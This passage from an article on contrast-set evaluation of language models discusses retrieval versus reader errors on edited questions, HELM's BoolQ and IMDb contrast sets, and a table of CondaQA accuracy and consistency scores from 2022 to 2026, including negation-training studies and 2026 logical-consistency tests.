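Zhang and colleagues consider retrieval the bottleneck. Changing one word barely altered DPR's representation of a question, and about 70% of the passages it retrieved were the same before and after an edit. But the table suggests that the reader also did worse. If it had used the retrieved answers as well on the edited questions as on the originals, exact match would have been about 40% on the AmbigQA questions and 44% on the others. By this estimate, worse retrieval explains only about a third of the fall on the AmbigQA questions and a quarter of the fall on the others.

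The estimate is rough, because a passage can contain the right words without answering the question. The ordinary test questions also had more accepted answers on average, which made an exact match easier. A better test would give the reader model a passage known to contain the evidence. Zhang and colleagues had identified such passages for 1,854 of the edited questions.

Memory may have contributed to the reader's errors. The reader was trained on the original questions, so it could have repeated "1992" when asked when Australia started using the coins. Counting how often its wrong answers matched the original ones would test this. Memory would help a model that had stored more facts, because all the edited answers are true. The scores come from a 2023 system built on that retriever, and current models may do much better even without retrieval.

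### The BoolQ and IMDb sets in HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tests models with edits that change the correct answer as well as edits that preserve it. The paper reports that the first kind is hard to generate automatically, so it uses contrast sets written by experts, which existed for only two of its 16 main tests. With room for only one sentiment dataset, the paper uses the IMDb film reviews because they already had a contrast set.

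Each model was given a few sample questions but was not fine-tuned on the dataset. Its score for a group of related examples was its lowest score on any example in the group. For these two datasets, that is equivalent to contrast consistency if the group includes the pivot.

As with GPT-J on BoolQ, several weak models had moderate accuracy on the film reviews but almost no consistency. OpenAI's babbage, with 1.3 billion parameters, got 52% of the reviews right but got every review right in only 8.6% of the groups. These scores are close to what a model would get by giving every review the same label, so babbage could hardly do the task.

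The strongest models did better. GLM had a worst-case score of 86.9% in 2022. The BERT model that Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned on IMDb had a consistency of 77.8% in 2020, with similar accuracy to GLM on the original reviews. If the two scores cover the same pairs, GLM was more consistent without any fine-tuning on the reviews.

HELM tested Natural Questions with and without passages but BoolQ only with them, so its BoolQ results don't show whether a model got an answer from the passage or from memory. Testing a model on the BoolQ contrast sets without their paragraphs would show how many of the sets it can pass from memory.

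Later work has not always kept the pairing. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests based on the European Union's AI Act, includes both contrast sets but reports ordinary accuracy. In its version of BoolQ, every modified question has the opposite answer to its original. If 62% of the originals have the answer "yes", as in BoolQ as a whole, a model that always answers "no" will get 62% of the modified questions right but have a consistency of zero.

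Measuring consistency can also reveal differences between models with similar accuracy. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues compared Flan-T5 with Tülu-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. The two had similar accuracy on BoolQ and ROPES, but Tülu-2 was less consistent.

### CondaQA scores since 2022

CondaQA, the crowdsourced negation dataset, has the longest series of scores of any reading-comprehension contrast set discussed here. The year in the table is when researchers reported the score. Consistency covers all four versions of a passage.

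| Year | Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | text-davinci-002 | None on CondaQA | 54.0 | 16.3 |
| 2022 | RoBERTa-large | CondaQA | 54.1 | 13.6 |
| 2022 | UnifiedQA-v2, 3 billion parameters | Other question sets, then CondaQA | 73.3 | 42.2 |
| 2025 | RoBERTa-large | CondaQA | 64.9 | 29.6 |
| 2025 | RoBERTa-large | Negation exercises, then CondaQA | 68.3 | 34.8 |
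| 2026 | RoBERTa-large | CondaQA | 54.1 | 12.7 |
| 2026 | RoBERTa-large | Negation exercises, then CondaQA | 68.0 | 33.4 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | None on CondaQA | 58.9 | 14.8 |
| 2022 | Humans | – | 91.9 | 81.6 |

The 2025 scores come from Rezaei and Blanco's *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on two tasks built from Wikipedia. In one, the model predicts from a sentence whether the next one contains a negation. In the other, it decides whether a second sentence is the true continuation of the first. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images", and the false one is "It displayed some images".

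Rezaei and Blanco used fixed rules to add or remove negations because GPT-4 and Llama 2 also kept changing other parts of the sentence. They suspect the models were avoiding false statements about the world. If so, anyone who uses a language model to write contrast sets may have the same problem, since many edits have to make a passage false.

Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, repeated the first exercise with more kinds of negation, including prefixes and suffixes, as in "unable", and phrases such as "no longer". Training on prefixes and suffixes helped most. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 13.9 points, compared with 3.4 in the 2025 study, but the final scores were almost the same because the model started lower. Without the exercises, it scored 54.1% in the 2026 study and 64.9% in the 2025 study. Further training on ordinary sentences, without any negation exercise,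 raised the 54.1% to 63.9%. Most of the 13.9-point gain may therefore reflect a poor first round of fine-tuning, with only about four points coming from the practice with negation.

The small Llama model had higher accuracy than text-davinci-002 but slightly lower consistency. It got both questions right in 62.5% of pairs with a paraphrase, but in only 30.1% of pairs with a scope edit, which usually changes the answer. The exercise made no statistically significant difference to its accuracy.

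UnifiedQA-v2 still has the highest score in the table because the later studies tested only small models. The table does not show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. A brief search found no 2026 score for such a model on CondaQA or any of the experts' reading-comprehension sets. The most recent score it found on the experts' sets is o3-mini's on DROP, from 2025.

The nearest 2026 evidence on larger models concerns logic problems. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers across different versions of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the problems and GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned explicitly before answering, it was consistent on 85.4%. GPT-5.4 had the most trouble with nested negation, where it was consistent on half of the problems. With explicit reasoning, it did better on those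 but much worse on problems with words such as "all" and "some", and its overall score did not improve.
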